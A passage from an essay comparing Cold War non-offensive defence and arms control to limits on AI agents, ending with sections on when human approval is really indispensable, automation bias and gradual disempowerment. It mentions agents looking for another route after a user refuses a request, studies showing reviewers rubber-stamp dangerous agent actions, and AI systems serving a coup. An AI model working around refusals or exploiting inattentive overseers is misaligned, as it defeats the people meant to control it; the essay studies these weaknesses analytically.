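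A great power that simply gave up its long-range forces could also make matters worse. Conetta supports non-offensive defence but thinks a sudden American withdrawal would be "remarkably destabilizing", because so many countries have planned their own forces around American ones. Great powers also restrain friendly states. He suggests that waning Soviet influence in the Persian Gulf probably contributed to Iraq's decision to invade.

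### Large states and small neighbours

A large country needs mobile troops to defend itself, and that mobility threatens its small neighbours even if the troops depend on a home network. Conetta writes that no amount of restructuring would give Estonia, a very small country, a robust defence on its own against a determined Russian attack.

A piece of arithmetic published in 1916 by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester shows why better organisation makes up for so little. Lanchester imagined two groups of soldiers who can all see and shoot at each other. Under those conditions a side's fighting strength is

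effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

If 100 defenders are each three times as effective as an attacker, their strength is 3 × 100², or 30,000. Two hundred attackers have a strength of 1 × 200², or 40,000, so they win with about 100 survivors. Defenders outnumbered five to one would need to be 25 times as effective as the attackers. Biddle warns that historical tests of the formula are inconclusive and that it is of little use for understanding whole campaigns. The formula also describes the kind of open fight that a dispersed defence tries to avoid. It therefore probably understates small countries' chances, but it does explain why a skilful defence can offset a modest disadvantage in numbers but not a huge one.

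Adding a third country causes a different problem, because two states can combine against one. Imagine three states, each with an attack strength of 60 and a defence of 110. Every pair meets the condition of mutual defensive superiority, because each state's defence exceeds the other's attack. But if two of them combine and their attack strengths simply add up to 120, they can defeat the third. Conetta argues that when each state tries to match all the others combined, the arms race has no natural stopping point. Non-offensive defence does help, because each state could raise its defence to 130 without alarming the others, whereas building up its attack would set off another round of the arms race. However, the cost grows with every potential enemy, and a poor country may not be able to afford it.

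Conetta's remedies are alliances, a universal pact to combine against any aggressor, and a standing international force. He considers the international force the most desirable of these and the least practicable. By some estimates it might need several hundred thousand people, plus a support organisation at least 40 per cent that size.

None of this solves the small country's problem, but Møller is right that non-offensive defence did not create it. Estonia has a large neighbour whatever kind of army it chooses. The objection refutes the claim that restructured armies could make everyone secure, but not the more modest claim that most countries would be safer with them.

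### Putting the forces back

Moving tanks back to the border in a crisis can look like the start of an attack, so an arrangement that seemed safe in peacetime may fail when it is needed.

How well this objection can be answered depends on the design. Conetta and Knight note that the infantry in a defensive web can mobilise fully without provoking anyone, because it cannot advance. With the web in place, the government has less need to rush its armour forward. This is a good answer for the spider and web, but a much weaker one for a tank-free zone defended by a few light units, because the government would want its tanks back in the zone early.

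In his September 1988 article "Nonoffensive Defense Is Overrated", Flanagan allowed that non-offensive defence might suit the Soviet leaders of the day, but asked what would happen if the Soviet Union went back to its old ways. A new leader can take over in a week, and if NATO had by then given up its own heavy forces because the previous leader had behaved well, it might be badly exposed. The same year, he and Andrew Hamilton estimated that NATO needed 40 divisions or their equivalent for a robust defence of central Europe, and would have at most 45 until American reserves arrived. They saw little room for cuts, given "the relative ease" with which Soviet forces could return after a withdrawal.

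Science for Peace found this exasperating. In its commentary, it asked how the conflict would ever end if NATO armed itself against hostile Soviet leaders and then stayed just as heavily armed against friendly ones in case they turned hostile. It also replied, more substantially, that once both sides had restructured, the Soviet Union would surely need longer to rebuild its ability to attack than NATO would need to adjust its defences.

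The commentary gave no figures for this, but the condition is easy to write down. Let *R* be the reversal time, *N* the time the other side takes to notice, and *A* the time it then needs to adjust. The defender is safe if

*R* > *N* + *A*

Suppose a state has scrapped its tanks and needs 36 months to build and crew new ones. If its neighbour notices after 6 months and needs another 12 to strengthen its defences, it has 18 months to spare. Now suppose the state only parked its tanks a few hundred kilometres away and can bring them back in a month. The neighbour may not even have noticed by then. (These figures are invented, but the contrast is realistic enough.)

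Each side had a point about a different case. Science for Peace was thinking of a Soviet Union that had given up its offensive forces, and Flanagan and Hamilton of one that had moved them. Even when the tanks have been scrapped, the reply holds only if the defender acts on what it sees. After several years of good relations, a government may prefer to believe that a new tank factory makes civilian goods, and *A* then includes the time it takes to change its mind.

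### Objections that reach beyond armies

None of these writers had AI in mind, so applying their objections to it is an inference. The artillery calculations don't apply, because they concern soldiers in holes. The large country's difficulty doesn't apply either, because it comes from geography and an AI system has no territory to cross to reach a threatened border.

The difficulty of classifying weapons as offensive or defensive applies almost unchanged to AI agents, because an inspector also has to judge an agent's tools in combination. This might be easier than judging an army, because a computer can list all of an agent's permissions. It might also be harder, because generals have had a century to learn what tanks can do, while people are still discovering what agents can do with ordinary tools.

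The problem of lost land has a rough counterpart in emergencies. If a hospital's agent detects a network intruder at night while the engineer on call is asleep, an agent with no power to disconnect anything can't shut down the hospital by mistake, but it can't cut off the intruder either. The hospital will probably want an override afterwards, and whoever can use the override can lift the limit. The hospital could split that power between two engineers, as Møller would split an invasion force between states, but it would then have to wake both before the agent could act.

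Unequal size also matters, because a large army has enough units to keep some ability to attack even if every unit is built for defence. Similarly, limiting what each AI agent may do does not limit what a company can do with ten thousand of them.

Of these objections, Flanagan's applies most strongly to limits on AI systems. An owner who accepts a limit today may face a new rival or have a new chief executive next year. The reply that rebuilding is slow doesn't hold for a software permission, which can be restored quickly.

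## What happened when states limited their ability to attack

No country has adopted non-offensive defence in full. Several have given up part of their ability to attack, and some kept those limits for decades. The Soviet Union made the largest such change and began it without a treaty.

### Gorbachev's unilateral cuts

On 7 December 1988 the Soviet leader told the United Nations that his armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years, whatever NATO did. According to *Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*, Soviet forces in eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union would lose 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. Units trained for assault landings and river crossings would leave too. The remaining divisions would give up so many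 tanks that their structure would become "unambiguously defensive".

Much of this could have come from the Western designs. Møller, for instance, suggested that an army do without river-crossing equipment. In *Beyond pleasant lunches* (2026), Charles Knight, who later worked with Lutz Unterseher and became his friend, describes one way the ideas may have reached Moscow. In January 1987 an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Bonn invited Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers. Unterseher correctly suspected that the man worked for the KGB, but decided to share the papers anyway because he used only open sources and wanted Soviet analysts to read them.

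One likely reader was Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of the Soviet institute that advised the government on the United States and Canada. He belonged to Anders Boserup's Pugwash group, and the historian Matthew Evangelista, who interviewed him in 1990, wrote that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced Kokoshin. Knight found no clear evidence that Kokoshin ever briefed Gorbachev, and could not establish who in Moscow had asked for the papers.

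Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2008) suggest other motives. Gorbachev had hoped to sign a nuclear arms treaty before President Reagan left office, and when that failed he wanted something to impress the next administration. In June 1988 Georgy Arbatov, Kokoshin's director, had cautiously suggested a unilateral step such as a large cut in tanks, mainly for its effect on European opinion and Washington. Gorbachev settled on the idea in late October. A few days later he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union was spending more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that publishing the figures would ruin his foreign policy.

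He therefore had reasons to cut forces that had nothing to do with Unterseher. The Western ideas may have influenced which units he cut, and Arbatov's memorandum is the closest thing to evidence of a link. But a staff officer who had never heard of non-offensive defence might also have started with tanks and bridges if ordered to make an army look less threatening.

No foreign government had a right to inspect these cuts, so Western intelligence agencies monitored them from outside. The US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) reported that by September 1989 about half the promised units and equipment had left eastern Europe, including three tank divisions and up to 2,800 tanks. Soviet forces were not destroying those tanks, although Marshal Akhromeyev had said in January that they would. Many went to units inside the Soviet Union, where they replaced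 older models. In the divisions that stayed, artillery battalions grew from 18 guns to 24.

The analysts still judged the withdrawal to be real. They expected a smaller force "optimized for defense, but still capable of smaller scale offensive operations", which would need a long mobilisation before it could attack deep into western Europe. The cuts had lengthened the Soviet reversal time without removing the ability to attack. William Waldegrave, a British minister, told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact would still lead NATO by about 2.5 to 1 in tanks and artillery, down from 3 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

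The cuts changed minds far more than those ratios suggest. According to minutes from the National Security Archive, Gorbachev told the Politburo later that month that critics had been able to say "not a single tank is withdrawn", and that the unilateral reduction had left "a huge impression". Nobody reversed the reduction. The communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, and over the next few years the Soviet Union and then Russia brought home nearly all the troops whose structure Gorbachev had promised to change.

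### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty in March 1989 and signed it in November 1990. It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and limited five types of weapon that an army would need for a large surprise attack. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* lists the limits for each alliance, and NATO (2006) reports how many of these weapons all the parties together still held in 2006.

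| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for both together | Held by all parties in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 | under 25,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 | under 45,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 40,000 | under 29,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 | under 8,000 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 | under 2,000 |

No single country could hold more than about a third of the total. The treaty also limited where the weapons could be. It set four nested zones around the centre of Europe, with the lowest limits in the innermost zone. That zone included Germany, Poland, Hungary and the Low Countries. Further limits applied to the northern and southern flanks, to stop either side from massing its forces there instead. The zones worked like a mild version of the tank-free zone, because a country that moved its armour towards the middle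 would break the treaty before it started a war. The zone limits did not apply to aircraft and helicopters, which can cross a zone in minutes.

Each party had to report its holdings every year, and to send a notification whenever a unit's share of the limited weapons changed by 10 per cent or more. The parties exchanged about 6,000 notifications a year, according to a Russian statement of 2001 reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors compared the reports with what they found. A country had to accept inspections equal in number to 20 per cent of its declared units and sites in the first 120 days, and 10 per cent in each of the next three years, according to *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate report.

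The Arms Control Association gives the best estimate of the number of inspections, about 6,000 by 2008, although another passage on the same page has "more than 4,000", which may be an older count. Nobody can give an exact total because eastern European countries kept no central record of their inspections of one another before June 1994, according to a 1996 history of the inspections on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). American records are better, and list 564 inspections between July 1992 and March 1996, with US inspectors joining another country's team in 290 of them. Only 16 were challenge inspections, which are inspections of undeclared sites that the host country may refuse. So the Americans mostly checked whether declarations were accurate, and spent much less time looking for undeclared weapons.

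Estimates of how many weapons the treaty removed range from 50,000 to more than 70,000. In *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Graef attributes the difference to the period each estimate covers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The parties announced 58,000 reductions by May 1996, while the Arms Control Association counts only 52,000 for the much longer period from 1992 to 2008, so the two figures must cover different things. The association also mentions 17,955 voluntary cuts below the treaty's limits. Adding those to the 52,000 gives almost exactly 70,000, which may be how the higher estimates arose. In *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, Rosa Hernández (2023) puts the total at more than 72,000. A NATO page from 2012 gives more than 100,000, far above any other count, without a breakdown. The weapons removed were not necessarily all destroyed,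 since countries could convert some to other uses.

The Soviet Union avoided part of the treaty's effect before signing it. *CFE Review Conference Held; Russian Compliance Urged*, by Boese, reports that it moved an estimated 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. That was about as many as the treaty later removed, though the move did put them a long rail journey from Germany. NATO protested, and in 1991 Moscow promised to dispose of some of them. By 2006, according to NATO, about 20,000 items east of the Urals were gone, which would leave well over half of what had been moved.

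It's also unclear how many of the reductions the treaty caused. Between July 1992 and November 1995 the United States cut its treaty-limited weapons in Europe from 12,846 to 4,718, mostly because it had sent troops to the Gulf War and was shrinking its army anyway. Russia's fell from 42,692 to 25,356 while its economy was collapsing. According to the inspection history, the treaty shouldn't be credited with either change. *CFE Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, goes further, judging that the new military balance "probably would have emerged in any case". Poor countries would have scrapped many old tanks without a treaty, but their neighbours would have been less sure of it without inspections.

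The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was written for two alliances, one of which had dissolved before the treaty came into force in 1992. At a summit in 1999, the parties agreed on a new version with a limit for each country. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia objected that ratification should not depend on the withdrawal, and that the Baltic states had joined NATO without being bound by any limits. On 12 December 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) records that Russia then refused every inspection and stopped supplying the required data.

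Eight months after the suspension, Russian troops were fighting in Georgia. NATO's members kept sending Russia their data and receiving its inspectors until November 2011. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and the treaty itself on 7 November 2023, when NATO announced that its members would suspend it "for as long as necessary". Germany's suspension took effect in April 2024, although the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) states that Germany still intends to keep to its national limits. The treaty formally bound Russia for 31 years, but foreign inspectors could check Russian forces for only about 15 of them.

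Russia could have complied fully with the treaty and still invaded its neighbours. In January 2007, in its last detailed declaration, it reported 23,266 treaty-limited weapons west of the Urals, below its overall limit of 28,216. It was breaking the separate limits for its flanks, as it had since its first war in Chechnya, but its permitted total was far more than Georgia's whole army had. The treaty was designed to balance two alliances. It did little to protect a small country next to a large one, the situation in which non-offensive defence was also weakest.

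Azerbaijan's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on inspection. In 2010 it declared over 160 tanks and about 140 artillery pieces above the treaty's limits, and said it could not comply while Armenian forces held part of its territory. The United States and its allies complained at meetings, but Azerbaijan kept arming, and in 2020 it went to war and retook much of that territory. The reporting system had made the excess known ten years before the war, but no government was willing to do much about it.

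### Range limits in Japan and South Korea

Japan limited its ability to attack without a treaty. Its 1947 constitution renounces war, and from about 1970 its governments described their policy as "exclusively defence-oriented". Japan would use force only after an attack and only as much as it needed, and would not own intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers or attack aircraft carriers. For a while it also altered its equipment to fit this policy. When it bought American F-4 Phantom fighters in the early 1970s, it had their bombing computers and in-flight refuelling gear removed, so that they could defend Japan but would struggle to bomb other countries.

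Japan relied on its parliament, press and published budgets, rather than foreign inspectors, to check these limits. This worked fairly well because a democracy can't easily hide a bomber fleet. But the limit on range was always a matter of policy. As early as 1956, the government had argued that the constitution would let Japan strike enemy missile bases if it had no other way to defend itself.

On 16 December 2022 Japan's cabinet adopted a strategy that called for "counterstrike" missiles able to hit targets in other countries, citing the growing missile forces of China and North Korea. Japan did not amend its constitution and still calls its policy exclusively defence-oriented. It ordered 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles, with a range of about 1,600 kilometres, and began extending the range of its own Type 12 missile from around 200 kilometres to around 1,000. In August 2025 the defence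 ministry announced that the first longer-range Type 12s would go to a base in Kumamoto by March 2026. On that schedule, a rich country with its own missile industry and a willing supplier needed a little over three years to reverse its limit, and did so in public view.

In 1979 South Korea accepted guidelines from its ally, the United States, that limited the range and payload of its ballistic missiles, in return for help with missile technology. The United States wanted to avoid an arms race on the peninsula. The two governments later loosened the guidelines in steps as North Korea's missiles improved.

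| Year | Limit on South Korean ballistic missiles |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Range of 180 km, payload of 500 kg |
| 2001 | Range of 300 km, payload of 500 kg |
| 2012 | Range of 800 km with 500 kg, or a heavier payload over a shorter range |
| 2017 | Range of 800 km, any payload |
| 2021 | None |

The United States could enforce the guidelines because South Korea depended on it for technology and protection. But from 2001 the guidelines set no range limit on cruise missiles with payloads under 500 kilograms, and South Korea built some that could fly more than 1,000 kilometres. South Korea also made use of each increase in the limit on ballistic missiles. In 2017, five years after that limit rose to 800 kilometres, it tested a missile with that range. In 2024, three years after the guidelines ended, it paraded the Hyunmoo-5, which reportedly carries a warhead of about eight tonnes.

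The limits on South Korea lasted 42 years and those on Japan about 50, far longer than the inspections of Russian forces. But both countries had an American guarantee, under which American bombers and missiles would strike an enemy's territory if needed. These cases show that a country can go without long-range weapons for decades when an ally has them, much as Møller's pooling scheme proposes, but they are weak evidence that it could do so alone.

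### Defensive structures in battle

Repeated use in war has shown that deep defences can stop tanks. At Kursk in July 1943, the Soviet army laid minefields, trenches and anti-tank guns in belts many kilometres deep, with armoured reserves behind them. German tanks advanced about 35 kilometres in the south and much less in the north. This was the spider and web model on a huge scale, but Soviet forces then went on the offensive and drove west. In 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, came closer to Afheldt's idea. Its small teams fought from prepared villages with anti-tank missiles and made Israel's advance slow and costly. But Hezbollah also fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel, so its campaign does not count as non-provocative defence.

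The war in Ukraine has provided far more evidence than either. When Russia invaded in February 2022, small Ukrainian units ambushed its columns strung out along the roads to Kyiv. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London concluded later that year that massed fire from two artillery brigades had done more to save the city than the shoulder-fired missiles many people credited. That fits the spider and web quite well, since it never relied on light infantry alone.

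In the summer of 2023 Ukraine counterattacked, hoping to reach the Sea of Azov, roughly 100 kilometres away. Russian troops had spent months preparing minefields, trenches and concrete obstacles, and the Ukrainians advanced less than 20 kilometres. Drones have since made attacking even harder. By 2025 either side could spot and hit a vehicle ten kilometres or more behind the front, so soldiers moved in groups of two or three. This resembles Boserup's proposal that scattered defenders concentrate only their fire. Russia took less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and about the same in 2025, with enormous loss of life.

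Defence has not succeeded everywhere, and a defensive web needs people to hold it. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres in days, because Russia had left that stretch of front thinly manned.

Two of the older objections to non-offensive defence look stronger after the war in Ukraine. Lost land proved as hard to retake as critics had feared, because in 2023 Russia held almost a fifth of the country behind the kind of defences that non-offensive defence recommends. Ukraine also wanted to be able to attack beyond the front line. It pressed its allies for long-range missiles, built drones that could hit oil refineries deep inside Russia, and sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024.

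Ukraine also had almost no ability to invade Russia in 2022, and Russia attacked it anyway. Non-offensive defence may calm a frightened neighbour, but it does little to stop a government that simply wants more land, except make the land harder to take.

NATO's eastern members have drawn on both parts of this experience. In January 2024 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to fortify their borders with Russia and Belarus. Estonia plans 600 bunkers and had begun installing them by the end of 2025. Poland is spending 10 billion zlotys on its East Shield, a programme of obstacles, fortifications and surveillance along its eastern and northern borders. The three Baltic states, Finland and Poland have also left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, in February 2026.

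That would make a respectable web, but the same countries are also buying many of the heavy mobile weapons that make up the spider. Poland has ordered 366 American and 360 South Korean tanks, and the Baltic states have bought rocket launchers that can fire missiles about 300 kilometres. Mengelkamp and colleagues had wanted Germany to keep its heavy armour at home until a crisis, because basing it permanently near the border might look to Moscow like preparation for an attack. Germany is instead permanently stationing a brigade in Lithuania, with about 5,000 people due there by the end of 2027. Lithuania would rather have the tanks nearby than rely on their arriving in time, which is understandable after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

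### Cause, coincidence and the lesson for AI

We can't tell from the end of the Cold War whether defensive restructuring keeps the peace. Gorbachev's cuts came 11 months before the Berlin Wall fell, so they were not simply a result of the collapse. But the same leader and the same shortage of money led to both the cuts and the refusal to hold eastern Europe by force. To isolate the effect of restructuring, we would need a state that restructured its army while its economy, alliances and quarrels stayed the same, and there has never been one. There is better evidence that limits reassure a rival, since the departure of Soviet tanks changed Western opinion much more than Soviet promises had.

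The historical evidence is clearer about how limits end. Circumstances changed after Russia, Japan and South Korea accepted theirs, and each country dropped them once its government decided they were too burdensome. Until then, each country's limits gave its neighbours time.

Applying this record to AI is an inference that does not appear in the military sources, but two parts of it seem likely to carry over. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of weapons by moving them out of the treaty's area, and a company might similarly put its unrestricted agents in a subsidiary or country that the rules don't cover. Software would be easier to move than weapons, which had to go by train. South Korea kept to its limits longest while it depended on the United States for technology, which suggests that a limit on AI will last longer if someone else controls a component the owner can't replace. That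 comparison might not hold, because the United States was South Korea's protector as well as its supplier, whereas a firm that sells chips or computing power usually earns more when its customers do without limits.

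## When a human is really necessary

South Korea kept to its missile limits for 42 years partly because it needed American technology that it could not replace. An employee or official can be similarly hard to replace in the work of an AI system. This is an inference from a case about states, and it may overstate the employee's importance, since most companies can replace a member of staff far more easily than South Korea could replace the United States. A person is indispensable if their refusal to take part would stop the task and nobody and nothing else could take their place in time.

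### Three refusals

Suppose the cooling fails in a company's server room and the technician on duty refuses to restart it. The company can have another technician there within an hour. If the servers can run for three hours without cooling, her refusal costs the company little more than a call-out fee. If they shut down after 20 minutes, she is indispensable that night. With *S* for the time it takes to find a substitute and *W* for the time the task can wait, the condition is

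*S* > *W*

The company could shorten *S* by training a second technician, or lengthen *W* by installing a spare cooling unit. Either change may make the first technician dispensable by next month, although her skills haven't changed.

It is less obvious whether a clerk who approves every payment without reading the list is necessary. If the software won't pay until somebody clicks, his refusal stops the payment, but only until his manager finds someone else to click or automates the click with a line of code.

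An officer's refusal can stop an operation if his superiors can't find a substitute. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops, China's 38th Group Army, against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors arrested him and sent the troops in under other commanders. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit, a far smaller force than Xu's, to storm the Russian parliament. Alpha's officers refused, the plotters found no other unit willing to do it, and the coup collapsed within a day.

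So a refusal works best when the possible substitutes refuse too, which is why workers strike together. The test applies to groups as well as individuals. A city can easily replace any one of its train drivers, but not all of them at once.

AI agents may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, asks what "deny" means when agents are designed to look for another path after a user turns down a request. If a user won't let an agent email a file, the agent may put it in a shared folder instead. Her refusal stops the task only if every route requires her approval, or that of someone else who would also refuse.

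People can also be necessary in different ways, and each kind of necessity ends differently.

| The person is needed to | Example | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Operate the system | A technician restarts the cooling | A better machine, or another technician |
| Authorise an action | A finance director holds one of the two keys that release a payment | A copy of the key, or a change in the rules |
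| Judge the work | A customer decides whether a design is what she wants | A reliable test that doesn't involve her |

One person may fill all three roles, but people often fill one without the others. A director who holds the only key and turns it for everyone is indispensable but checks nothing. An auditor may judge the work very well, but if the board can ignore her reports, the work can continue without her.

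### Approval as a formality

Many proposals for keeping people in control of AI rely on authorisation. The agent proposes an action and a person approves it. Suppose the agents in an accounts department propose 600 actions in an eight-hour day and one reviewer has to approve each of them. She has

8 × 60 × 60 ÷ 600 = 48 seconds

for each action, without a break. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do 96 a day, and the department needs seven reviewers or far fewer proposals. Otherwise she will skim.

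*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the raw invoice rows into the file. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55 per cent of the forbidden actions. Another group also saw the original instruction, the exact action and a sentence explaining where the file came from. They took 33 seconds and still approved 24 per cent.

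If six of the reviewer's 600 actions are harmful, at those rates she would let through about three with the ordinary prompt and one or two with the better one. She would probably do worse in practice, because only one in a hundred of her requests would be bad, compared with half of the volunteers'.

Careful checking takes much longer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the programmers knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, 600 actions would take 108 hours. This is an upper estimate for the accounts department, because a programming task is bigger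 than most approvals and the times include getting the agent to write the code. Programmers who missed a defect were usually still confident in their work, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use. That alone proves little, because most of the commands are presumably harmless. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a point the reviewer in the accounts department would reach in 40 minutes.

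An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. The company was making the case for its own product, and testers with no project to lose may be unusually careless. But the decision shows how the second half of the test works in practice, because the people who clicked "approve" were replaceable and the checker now does their job by default in those sessions.

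*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had already switched to automatic approval, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often must either answer the prompts themselves or hand them to an automatic reviewer over which they may have little control.

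*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) supports a more favourable reading of this behaviour. It reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, although the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical details and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. Under the test, however, a person who can only interrupt is no longer indispensable to the task, because it carries on if they do nothing, whereas a task that needs their approval would stop.

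Knowing the subject helps people resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Training people to use AI may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that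 covered evaluating AI output critically. Those who received wrong advice in three of their six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had no planted errors.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake of their own in 29. The pathologists' rate is lower than the radiologists' partly because the 560 assessments include many where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 per cent of answers from the general public followed incorrect advice, against 3.9 per cent from cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets' lower rate suggests that some groups resist bad advice better than others.

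The effort a check takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra work. Better displays help only to a limited extent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of showing an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong.

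Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before starting. They may often reject a plan because it isn't what they had in mind, not because it is dangerous, but at least they are reading it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) lists what a reviewer needs for a sign-off to be more than a formality: the evidence to judge the action, the time to look at it, and the power to override or stop the system. A reviewer who lacks these is mostly there to take the blame if something goes wrong.

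### Rulers who need people

Even if the machines make no mistakes for a person to catch, it still matters politically who is indispensable, because people whom a ruler needs can make demands on the ruler.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well mainly because they could not run without them. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also simply by being needed. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. A café sells coffee to ordinary people because they have wages, and they have wages because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose their wages and the café loses much of its reason to serve them. Similarly, a state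 funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens are represented.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence, perhaps permanently, without anyone planning it, an outcome they call gradual disempowerment. In their account, firms that keep people in their decisions lose business to firms that don't, and the firms that win use their money to influence the laws that might have protected workers.

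*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the same idea to someone who intends to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse, as Alpha's officers did. AI systems loyal to one person could take over all of these jobs. One remedy the paper proposes is to build AI systems that would refuse to help with a coup. This would replace the soldiers' refusal with a behavioural restraint, which would hold only as long as nobody retrained the system.

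Being needed has never guaranteed anyone decent treatment. Caribbean sugar plantations could not have run without enslaved workers, yet those workers had almost no say in anything because their owners could punish a refusal and made it very hard to organise one. Kulveit and colleagues grant that societies which depended on people have still committed genocide. They argue that dependence nevertheless set an outer limit, since a system that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. However, people could live under such a system for a very long time before it did.

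A better answer is that coercion also requires people. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like beasts, but had to lead his guards by their opinion. The guards can refuse, so even a cruel ruler has to keep some people content. This protects the guards much better than it protects everyone else, and automated guards would remove that protection. The argument from cooperation is therefore more convincing for soldiers, police and the officials who carry out orders than for the workforce in general.

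Dependence on citizens helps keep governments honest, but strong institutions can too. Norway's state gets a large part of its income from oil and gas, which take few workers to produce, and Norway is still a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, and they have lasted. That is some comfort, but only a limited one, because the government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, civil servants and nurses.

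Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out conflict. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, sometimes before it happens. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, where the belief that the bank will fail is enough to make it fail. Widespread fear of being replaced could likewise change the course of AI long before anyone is replaced.

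This makes a quiet, gradual loss of influence less likely than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. But strikes and protests depend on leverage that automation would remove. A general strike is a serious threat only while people do most of the work. Jedlička's point is therefore strongest in the early years of automation, and resistance that starts late may fail.

Keeping people indispensable also costs money. If a law made the accounts department hire its seven reviewers when an automatic checker would do just as well, customers would pay seven salaries for very little. The reviewers would gain little power, because their strike would stop the payments only while the law forbade the company to switch to the checker. Their leverage would belong to whoever could repeal the law. Paying people to do work that a machine could take over keeps them employed, which may be worthwhile for other reasons,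 but it doesn't make them indispensable. It would be cheaper and probably more effective to protect a few posts where a refusal matters a great deal, such as those that control weapons, arrests or the power supply.

### Whether some participation will always remain

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem may be less serious than this, because some human participation will persist however capable AI becomes.

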